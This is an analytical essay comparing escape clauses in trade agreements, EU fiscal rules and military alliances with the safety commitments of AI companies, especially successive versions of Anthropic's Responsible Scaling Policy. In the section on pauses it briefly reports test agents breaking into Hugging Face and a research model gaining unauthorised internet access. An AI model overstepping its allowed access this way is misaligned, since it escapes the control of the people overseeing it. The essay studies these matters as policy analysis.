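Adding an escape clause to the treaty lets a government raise its tariffs for one year if it pays a price $k$. In a quiet year, when $B$ is less than $k$, the government keeps its promise. In a harder year it pays, raises the tariff and returns to the treaty the year after. The other country accepts this because it may want to do the same one day. This works as long as $k$ is no higher than a limit $K$, the price at which a government would be equally happy to pay or to leave for good. A government that cares less about the future has a lower $K$, so $k$ has to be lower to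 keep that government in the treaty.

If the price is too low, governments escape so often that the treaty achieves little. If it is above $K$, the treaty looks strict and works well until the first severe shock, which is certain to come eventually, and then a government leaves. Rosendorff and Milner find examples of both problems in agreements on exchange rates. Under the postwar Bretton Woods system, a country could devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase so vague that governments often appealed to it. The later European Exchange Rate Mechanism allowed fewer and fewer changes in exchange rates as monetary union approached, and Britain and Italy left in 1992.

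Rosendorff and Milner's evidence that the use of safeguards depends on what governments must give up comes mainly from comparing them with kinds of protection that require giving up less. Under American safeguard law, industries brought 92 cases between 1975 and 1990 and got protection in 13. Dumping and subsidy cases averaged 92 a year at their peak in the early 1980s. Firms may simply have chosen the procedure they were more likely to win. Rosendorff and Milner reply that safeguard cases were harder to win because they required the government to give up more, which is plausible but hard to prove.

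### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the price of escape can matter. Suppose that the cost to a state of keeping its promise in a given year, $c$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the state breaks the promise, its partners lose 40. Strict compliance in every year counts as zero, and other rules are scored by how much better or worse off they leave everyone.

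If escape is free, the state always uses it, because complying always costs something. The state saves 50 on average and its partners lose 40, so the joint gain is $50-40=10$. This is better than strict compliance, but many of the escapes are wasteful. In a year when complying would cost the state only 5, for example, it still escapes and its partners lose 40.

Now suppose that the state must pay its partners 40 in compensation each time. It escapes only when complying would cost more than 40, which happens 60% of the time. In those years the average cost of complying is 70, halfway between 40 and 100. The payment moves money from one side to the other and cancels out in the total, so the joint gain is

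$$0.6\times(70-40)=18.$$

Finally, suppose that there is no legal escape, but the state can still breach the agreement. A breach destroys cooperation that was worth 60 to the state. It therefore breaches when complying would cost more than 60, which happens 40% of the time, at an average cost of 80. Its partners lose 40 as before, and the 60 is simply gone:

$$0.4\times(80-40-60)=-8.$$

Forbidding escape thus gives a worse joint result than perfect compliance would, because the state does not comply perfectly. The table shows each side's share of each result.

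| Rule | Share of years in which the state departs | State | Partners | Joint result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict compliance | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Free escape | 100% | +50 | −40 | +10 |
| Escape for compensation of 40 | 60% | +18 | 0 | +18 |
| No legal escape, breach costs 60 | 40% | +8 | −16 | −8 |

The best price is equal to the harm. For any compensation $p$ up to 60, the joint gain is

$$G(p)=\int_p^{100}\frac{c-40}{100}\,dc=\frac{(100-p)(p+20)}{200},$$

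which is highest at $p=40$. A price of 20 or 60 still gives a gain of 16, so moderate mistakes do little damage. But at any price above 60 the state would rather breach than pay, and the result drops straight from 16 to −8. The 60 here plays the part of Rosendorff and Milner's limit $K$. Negotiators who are unsure of the right price should therefore worry more about setting it too high than too low.

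The example generously assumes that everyone knows the harm is 40 and that the state pays. In a real dispute, the exporter would claim 80 and the importer 10. A state that expects never to pay can escape for free, whatever compensation the treaty requires.

The third assumption is that compensation can repair the damage. Lower tariffs on a country's other exports can make up for three years of lost steel sales. But compensation can't bring back someone killed by a landmine, and some harm from AI could be just as irreversible.

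The joint result also depends on who gets the money. If the state had to spend the 40 on lawyers and paperwork, the joint result would be $0.6\times(70-40-40)=-6$, worse than strict compliance. In Rosendorff and Milner's own model, the partner does not receive the price either, but paying it is still worthwhile because it preserves an agreement that would otherwise end.

### Proof instead of payment

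In practice, compensation is the theory's weak point. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc found, in 2009 work summarised by Helfer, that compensation and retaliation declined to a trivial role even as the number of Article XIX measures grew. According to the standard theory, governments should then have overused safeguards, because the need to compensate was supposed to restrain them.

Pelc argues that another method, which he calls an appeal to exception, took over. The government must show that its circumstances meet stated criteria, such as serious injury to an industry, and other members can challenge its account before WTO judges. The best-known case is the successful challenge to Bush's steel tariffs. The EU's escape clause for defence spending works similarly, because governments must account for the money but pay nothing for the exemption.

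In the worked example, judges who could observe the state's true cost and allowed an escape only when it exceeded 40 would produce the same joint gain as compensation does, 18, but divide it differently. The state would be better off by 42 on average, and its partners worse off by 24. That may be acceptable among countries that all expect to need the clause equally often, but it is a bad deal for a country that rarely needs it.

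Proof also depends on what outsiders can see. Rosendorff argues in *Transparency and Flexibility* that agreements can allow more escapes when partners can distinguish a government under real pressure from one that is taking advantage. A trade panel can check import figures and factory closures, but it has much less to go on when a minister says the evidence of a threat is secret.

Human rights treaties offer a less encouraging comparison. Many of them let a government suspend some rights in an emergency if it notifies the other parties and explains itself. Helfer describes research covering 1976 to 2007, which found that stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use these clauses and usually stated which rights they were suspending and for how long. Governments without such courts generally didn't give these details, and they kept their suspensions in place year after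 year. A duty to explain seems to work best on governments that already answer to judges and voters at home.

### Do escapes lead to deeper commitments?

Supporters of escape clauses say that governments promise more when they know they can get out. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this using antidumping duties, the most widely used escape in world trade. A country cannot easily impose these duties without a domestic law that sets up antidumping investigations, so they compared countries with and without such a law.

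Countries with an antidumping law were more likely to join the WTO, agreed to lower ceilings on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, estimates that the tariffs they charged were about 30% lower, so a country that would otherwise have charged 10% would charge about 7%.

Countries that adopt antidumping laws may already differ from those that don't. A government that plans to open its markets may pass such a law first to calm its steelmakers. Richer countries are also more likely to have the officials and lawyers needed to administer one, and they may have lower tariffs for other reasons. Kucik and Reinhardt found that joining the WTO also made countries more likely to adopt an antidumping law. They therefore modelled the decisions together, and the three results held.

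This correction is better than a simple comparison, but it is not conclusive. It needs something that makes a country more likely to pass an antidumping law without affecting its tariffs in any other way, and few things in trade politics meet that condition. Antidumping is also much easier to use than a safeguard, so the results may not carry over to escape clauses that place a serious burden on the country using them.

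Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) also found that, in trade agreements between smaller groups of countries, deeper agreements had more escapes. This could be because escapes make governments willing to promise more, but it could equally be because governments that have promised a great deal get nervous and ask for more escapes.

The deeper commitments may also be less real than they appear. *Tariff Liberalization and Increased Administrative Protection* links the tariff cuts that governments agreed in 1994 to greater use of antidumping afterwards. If a government lowers a tariff and then replaces it with an antidumping duty, it has opened its market less than its commitment suggests. According to Kucik, the number of countries with antidumping laws grew from 8 in 1980 to nearly 100 in 2008, and the number of new measures each year grew from 18 to 200.

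Kucik replies that the losses are too small to cancel the gains. Estimates suggest that antidumping reduces United States trade by about 2%, while joining the world trade system raises a country's trade by about 40%. But the 40% is the benefit of joining a system that includes escape clauses, and we can't tell how much the clauses contributed unless we know how many countries would have joined without them. Kucik also concedes that there is very little evidence that using antidumping consistently promotes trade. The best argument for escape clauses is therefore that they reassure governments when they sign, not that using them does any good.

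Kucik's study of 330 trade agreements since 1960 strengthens the objection about different countries. Firms that compete with imports want loose escape rules, while exporters want strict ones because they lose sales when another country escapes or retaliates. Kucik finds that the balance between these two groups in a country's economy strongly predicts the rules that country gets, particularly when the country has a large market to bargain with.

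In 1998, for example, Turkey made trade agreements with Slovakia and Hungary that removed tariffs on industrial goods within three years. The Slovak agreement restricted all five common kinds of escape, while the Hungarian one restricted only two. In the ten years the agreements lasted, the parties used an escape only once, when Turkey took action against Hungarian plastic pipes. Slovakia made the same tariff promises as Hungary under stricter rules, so it evidently did not need easy escapes to agree to them. Hungary, which imported about three times as much from Turkey, may have needed easy escapes.

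## AI safety thresholds and what happened when they came near

Trade rules let a government escape its promises when imports surge. Several AI companies have written escape clauses into their safety policies that depend on what rival companies do. Because the policies are voluntary, a company can also rewrite its promises on its own, which Turkey and Slovakia could not do with theirs.

### If-then commitments

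*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), which Holden Karnofsky wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, describes how commitments that tie safeguards to a dangerous capability might work. In its main example, the capability is guiding a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. A company whose model had this capability could release it only if determined users failed to get that help from it, and would have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

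Such a commitment could appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. Someone who thought such models were decades away could accept it because it would require little beyond running some tests. But the promise is easy to keep only while the threshold is far off, which makes it weak for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave.

It is also hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to have novices try to build a weapon with the model's help, so companies mostly use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these is probably safe, but one that passes may still be unable to guide anyone through building a weapon.

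Karnofsky expected competitors to cause problems and suggested an escape clause for early, voluntary commitments. The clause would let a company stop keeping its promise if a developer that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models. He also warned that, in the long run, voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of this kind. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds. That pledge contains no exception for what rivals do.

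### One exception in three versions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised to pause development and release if its models reached the next level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, trace how the exception to this promise changed.

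In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a case where "a clearly bad actor" was expanding its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help to stop it. Few ordinary commercial rivals would fit that description.

The second version, from October 2024, was much wider. It applied if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards. It no longer required a malicious rival or an emergency. Anthropic set a modest condition on using it, promising to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

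Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise to pause, so it needed no such exception. Anthropic kept its existing protections but moved its most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

In an appendix, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that the catastrophic risk is contained. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen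 them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

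Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and newer models were available before such trials finished. Some safeguards for later levels also looked impossible for one company to build.

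Williams and Freund also report an argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models were still below a threshold, because declaring it crossed would have brought very expensive safeguards or even a pause. EU ministers had a similar incentive when they voted on each other's deficits.

The competition argument is serious, but Anthropic changed its policy before the problem it described had occurred. In the same document it wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", and it did not claim that a reckless rival had forced it to use the 2024 exception. Using the exception would have required Anthropic to make a judgement about a particular rival and a public case to the US government, whereas changing the policy required only the approval of its own board, in consultation with a trust that helps oversee the company.

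Critics called this a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the old commitments when making important decisions. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic and led the rewriting, had expected such complaints. On the day Anthropic released version 3.0, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

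The first half of Karnofsky's defence is correct. The second half fits the 2024 text much better than the 2023 text, whose exception covered something close to the end of the world. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. A company that benefits from that impression has some duty to correct it, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic did not correct it.

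Their view is mixed. They first reacted badly because, without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. They became more positive after studying the new duties, especially the regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. They had never thought a pause likely, and prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

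The old policy worked once, in May 2025, when Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for models that might help people make biological weapons, without waiting to be certain that the models had crossed the threshold. Earlier that month it had made the safeguards somewhat easier to meet by narrowing the security part, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse by outside users was the greater danger.

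### What other companies wrote about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a stricter exception than Anthropic's second one. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has produced a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must also announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is looser. The company presents its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and says that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

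| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Bring about an extreme emergency | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards and press for regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Produce a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, publicly, to a level still above the rival's |
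| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Fail to adopt similar protocols | Not adopt its own |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nothing | Treat the strongest safeguards as recommendations |

OpenAI's conditions resemble those for a trade safeguard, because the company has to show that its circumstances meet stated criteria. But a trade panel can review a safeguard, while OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met its conditions. One developer's use of its clause could also trigger another's. If one developer drops its protections, a second may lawfully lower its own, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's rule that its protections must stay stronger than the rival's would slow this down, provided OpenAI can tell how strong the rival's protections are.

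### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic revised one threshold several times as its models came closer to it. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic added it in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025.

| Version | Threshold for AI research | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, lower level | A model can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels |
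| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Carry out a list of security, monitoring and testing measures |
| April 2026 | The same, but clearly about the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | The same list |
| July 2026 | Progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | The same list |

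On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level. But it admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that level and the duty to make an affirmative case.

The timing looks bad, though Anthropic still did some of the work. On the same day in February, it published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers, and its new risk reports cover some of the same issues. But it dropped the obligation to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

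Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides two ways to meet the threshold. The first is for a set of models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the pace of progress to double, compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has sustained without such help. A footnote explains that doubling the pace means fitting two periods' progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold over some period, the combined gain is $3 \times 3 = 9$, and at twice the pace it is $9^2 = 81$, not 18.

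The July revision also ruled out the case where AI makes research far faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress dry up and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic excluded this case because it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, which is a reasonable aim. But the words "observe or expect" make the threshold easier to meet, since Anthropic does not have to wait for the acceleration to show up in its results.

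### November 2026

That October Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares its successive filings. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

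Three days later METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published two studies based on the company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase.

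The other study, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked back at the models of 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. In August Anthropic had publicly said that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of that report. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

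If METR's range is a fair guide to how precisely anyone can measure this, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. By contrast, ministers in Brussels could argue about how to respond to a deficit of 3.8% without wondering whether the true figure was 2%.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A document dated the day before said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic had required METR to remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other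 developers move faster.

Still, Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have waited. A company should be more willing to admit crossing a threshold when doing so triggers a lighter obligation, and this case fits that prediction. Securities law may also have encouraged the declaration, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

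### What the policy required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4 it had to:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything";
- assess its models' behaviour systematically;
- become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
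- report on all this, subject to outside review.

Some of this work was already under way or finished. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal for testing its safeguards on 6 October, five weeks before it declared the threshold met. One would hope for such early preparation when people can see a trigger coming, but it also means that crossing the threshold changed less than a reader of the 2023 policy would have expected.

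The appendix still required Anthropic to delay developing a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic could show that the risk was contained. But Anthropic alone decides whether it has such a lead. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would mean that the condition almost never holds.

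As of early December, Anthropic had not rewritten the policy in response. Its policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as current (Anthropic, 2026). In its filing, Anthropic had promised further reports and said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

### Pauses that no rule required

Anthropic paused anyway on 30 November, twenty days after the filing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how far a model's behaviour matches what people want). He said that no incident had caused the decision and that the company took it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He did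 not present the delay as a duty under the policy, which since April has stated that Anthropic may pause even when its appendix does not require it.

Anthropic made other concessions besides the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had moved earlier. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Critics had been pressing the company hard, and more than 100 people had protested outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

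Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster. One day's trading cannot show what a delay costs in the long run.

OpenAI also paused some training twice between August and October. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). A month earlier, agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

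During that second pause, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

No published trigger appears to have required any of these decisions. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development if a model reaches a "critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement before the company has suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not give that as its reason for either pause. The September pause followed a containment failure, which can happen with a model at any capability level. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to applying a rule, since Jain referred to company standards, but alignment is not among the capabilities the framework tracks.

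OpenAI adopted written rules afterwards. By November it required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. It had also built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, which someone still has to give.

These episodes are evidence against the claim that no company will ever slow down alone. They also show the limits of relying on goodwill, because each company chose when to stop and for how long, and OpenAI's pauses lasted two weeks or less. Amodei seems to see this problem, since in the same essay he called for laws that would block the training or release of models past certain thresholds unless safety improved to match. Such laws would be close to what Anthropic promised on its own in 2023, but they would also bind its rivals.

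### From companies to states

The companies' record is most useful for showing how hard it is to measure whether a threshold has been crossed. A government inspector would face the same ambiguous biology tests and the same argument over whether 1.97 counts as 2, probably with less access than METR had. The record also shows the risk of letting a party define the threshold that binds it. Anthropic had plausible reasons for each revision, but it always judged those reasons itself, as states do under a supreme-interests clause.

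The companies' record is much weaker evidence on whether states would keep an agreement. Anthropic could change its promise without anyone else's consent, but a state usually needs the consent of others to change a treaty, so rewriting one would probably be harder than the companies' experience suggests. However, states can cheat in secret or withdraw, and there is no higher government that could pass a law on the subject.

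Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because its rivals had made no matching promise. An agreement that bound them all would remove that reason, as proponents of a coordinated pause hope. Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence about whether a mutual promise would hold, unless the parties suspect each other of cheating. Each could then argue again that it shouldn't pause while its rivals continue.

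The sample is also very small, and most of these events come from one company, partly because it publishes each version of its policy with a list of changes. A company that published less would appear to have changed its policy less often.

### The EU moves its own deadline

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the one good case of a government reaching a deadline in its own AI law. The Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess borrowers, to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The trigger for these duties was a date, so no measurement was needed to tell whether it had been reached.

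| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late, and many member states had been slow to appoint authorities to enforce the rules. Businesses had also lobbied for more time, and the Commission wanted to reduce the burden of regulation on European companies.

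The Commission first proposed a new trigger. The duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for regulated products, and no later than the dates in the right-hand column. The Parliament and the Council preferred certainty and replaced the trigger with those dates.

The missing standards were a real problem, because a company cannot easily show that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out. But the EU itself had asked for the standards, and it could have delayed only the duties that depended on them. Digital rights campaigners saw the change as deregulation.

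The first duties would have applied on 2 August 2026 if the EU had done nothing, just as automatic spending cuts in the United States take effect unless legislators act. In both cases, this default protected the obligation only until enough legislators agreed to change it. The EU postponed those duties, but its powers to inspect and fine the developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, began on that date as planned.

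## How often triggered obligations are honoured

The EU postponed its AI duties before they took effect, so nobody knows how well companies would have complied with them. Military alliances offer the most direct count of how often states keep such promises, because governments have less chance to change a promise when a war breaks out, and an attacked country's allies either come to help or don't.

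### Allies at war

*Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) found that states honoured 74.5% of their alliance commitments in wars between 1816 and 1944. Studies from the 1980s had found that states joined their allies' wars only about a quarter of the time, but those studies didn't check what each treaty had promised. Some of the allies that didn't join had promised only to consult or to remain neutral, or had limited their promise to a particular enemy.

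*Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) extended the data to 2003. The overall rate fell to 50%, with a sharp drop after 1945. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for Norway's defence research institute, gives that paper's results for defence pacts alone as 41.18% for the whole period and 13.95% after 1945. It also gives the number of tests in each period, from which readers can calculate how many promises the allies kept.

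| Period | Defence pacts tested | Honoured | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816–1944 | 59 | 36 | 61% |
| 1945–2003 | 43 | 6 | 14% |
| Whole period | 102 | 42 | 41% |

The percentages fit whole numbers of cases, so the figures are at least consistent with each other. But comparing 74.5% with 14% is misleading, because the higher figure includes non-aggression pacts, which a state can honour by doing nothing. For defence pacts alone, the rate falls from 61% to 14%, which is still a very large drop.

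Both studies start from a list of wars. For each war, the researchers look up which treaties the participants had signed and whether the war was the kind of event each treaty named. Each treaty that applies counts as a separate case, so one big war can produce several cases. An ally honours its promise if it fights on its partner's side, or if it stays neutral when it promised only neutrality. It breaks the promise if it stays out after promising to fight, or if it joins the other side.

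These definitions matter a lot. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann count only wars between states with at least 500 battle deaths within a year, and an ally counts as taking part only if it sends at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 soldiers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 therefore don't count, although they are the only event for which NATO has invoked its mutual-defence clause.

Storm identifies five cases in the data since 1945 where the United States had a defence commitment, and by this method it honoured none of them. Two are from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, when the United States had promised to defend both countries. Another is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American warships escorted Taiwan's supply convoys but did not join the fighting. Almost all American two-party defence treaties require each side only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance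 with its constitutional processes". Escorting a convoy could plausibly satisfy that requirement, and Storm argues that researchers should count support short of war as honouring a commitment.

However, the American cases cannot explain the fall after 1945. Counting all five as honoured would be far too generous, and would still give a rate of only 11 out of 43, or 26%. An unpublished 2003 paper that Leeds co-wrote also found a lower rate once it included later wars, with allies fighting alongside their partners 52% of the time between 1816 and 1991.

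The newest count, in Chiba, Johnson and Leeds's *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025), is more favourable. They estimate that over two centuries states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars triggered and violated about one-third. They too find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances with many members, but trace this to a few closely related cases.

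They also produce separate estimates for alliances and for individual allies. Suppose an enemy attacks one member of a ten-member pact, and six of the other nine send troops. Counting by ally gives six promises kept and three broken, while counting by alliance gives a single case, and the researcher has to decide whether six out of nine counts as keeping the promise. If the same pact fails in three connected wars, those failures alone can noticeably lower the average in a sample of 43.

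*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (Leeds, 2003) found that states were more likely to violate their alliance commitments when their power or political system had changed since they signed. Great powers and non-democracies were also more likely to do so. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* suggests that states tend to take on unreliable partners as part of a group, which may explain the poor record of larger pacts.

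### Staying below a limit

Budget rules provide far more data than wars. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) counts more than 120 countries with numerical limits on spending, deficits or debt. The most detailed records cover the EU. *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020), written by staff of the European Fiscal Board's secretariat, scores every member on four rules for every year from 1998 to 2019. The table shows the share of country-years in which governments met each rule.

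| Rule | 1998–2007 | 2008–2011 | 2012–2019 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit of no more than 3% of GDP | 67% | 33% | 77% | 64% |
| Debt below 60% of GDP, or falling fast enough | 80% | 59% | 61% | 69% |
| Structural balance (the budget without the effects of the economic cycle and one-off measures) | 43% | 34% | 56% | 46% |
| Growth of government spending | 31% | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| Average of the four | 55% | 42% | 61% | 55% |

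Some of these scores are hypothetical, because they cover years before a country joined the EU or before a rule existed. The spending rule dates from 2011, so the 31% in its first column is how often governments happened to meet its terms before it existed.

Compliance varies even more between countries than between rules. Luxembourg, Sweden, Denmark, Bulgaria, Finland, Ireland and Estonia met the rules at least two-thirds of the time, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France did so a third of the time or less. Governments with debts above 90% of GDP averaged 42% compliance, compared with 70% for those with debts below 60%. This gap is partly due to reverse causation, since breaking deficit rules adds to debt.

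Larch and Santacroce deliberately ignore the legal exceptions and compare the numbers directly with the rule, though they excuse a deficit that exceeds 3% by up to half a percentage point for a single year. They can therefore count a government as failing to comply even when it has used an escape clause properly.

A bigger problem with using these figures to judge triggered obligations is that they count a government as compliant even when the rules require nothing difficult of it, such as when its deficit is 2% of GDP. Scoring alliances this way would count every year of peace as a promise kept. In 2007, more than 80% of EU members met both the deficit and debt rules, largely because the economy was booming. Then the financial crisis came, and over the next four years governments met the deficit rule only a third of the time.

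An annual score can also understate compliance. Once a deficit goes over 3%, the state must correct it by a deadline, which can take years. Germany's deficit was above the limit from 2002 to 2005, and all four years count against it, although it met its final deadline a year early. It would have scored the same if it had ignored the Council for those four years.

There is some evidence about what governments do after exceeding the deficit limit. Larch and Santacroce found only one period, 2011 to 2013, in which compliance with the deficit rule improved while the economy was getting worse. Most members were then in a deficit procedure or a rescue programme, and were also under pressure from investors. In later figures from the same database, which run to 2021, structural balances were about half a percent of GDP closer to the rule in years when countries were in the procedure. Neither finding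 separates the effect of the procedure from the effect of investor pressure.

Reuter (2015), in *National numerical fiscal rules*, studied 23 national rules in 11 EU countries and found that governments complied in only about half the years. But after a government adopted a rule, its budget tended to move towards the limit, which suggests that a rule can influence budgets even when governments don't comply with it.

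Debt limits seem to be the hardest to return to. Davoodi, Elger and colleagues (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils*, report that governments worldwide have found it very difficult to get back under a debt limit after breaching it. A later IMF paper with the same main title, by Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), describes deviations from both deficit and debt limits as widespread and persistent. Acalin and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, recommend that the rule itself set out the timetable and measures for correcting a breach before one happens.

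Governments also tend to use the leeway they are given. From 2011 the EU treated a government as broadly compliant with the structural balance and spending rules if it missed them by no more than 0.5% of GDP. The average miss then settled at around 0.5%, which Larch and Santacroce call a "magnet" effect. In 2026 Estonia similarly planned to use its whole defence allowance.

### The cases side by side

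The table compares the main cases by their design. In the rows about escape clauses, tariffs and treaty exits, the trigger is the event that permits the escape. The default is what happens if nobody makes a decision, and the price and end date apply to the escape.

| Case | Who declares the trigger | Default | Who judges an escape | Price | End date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
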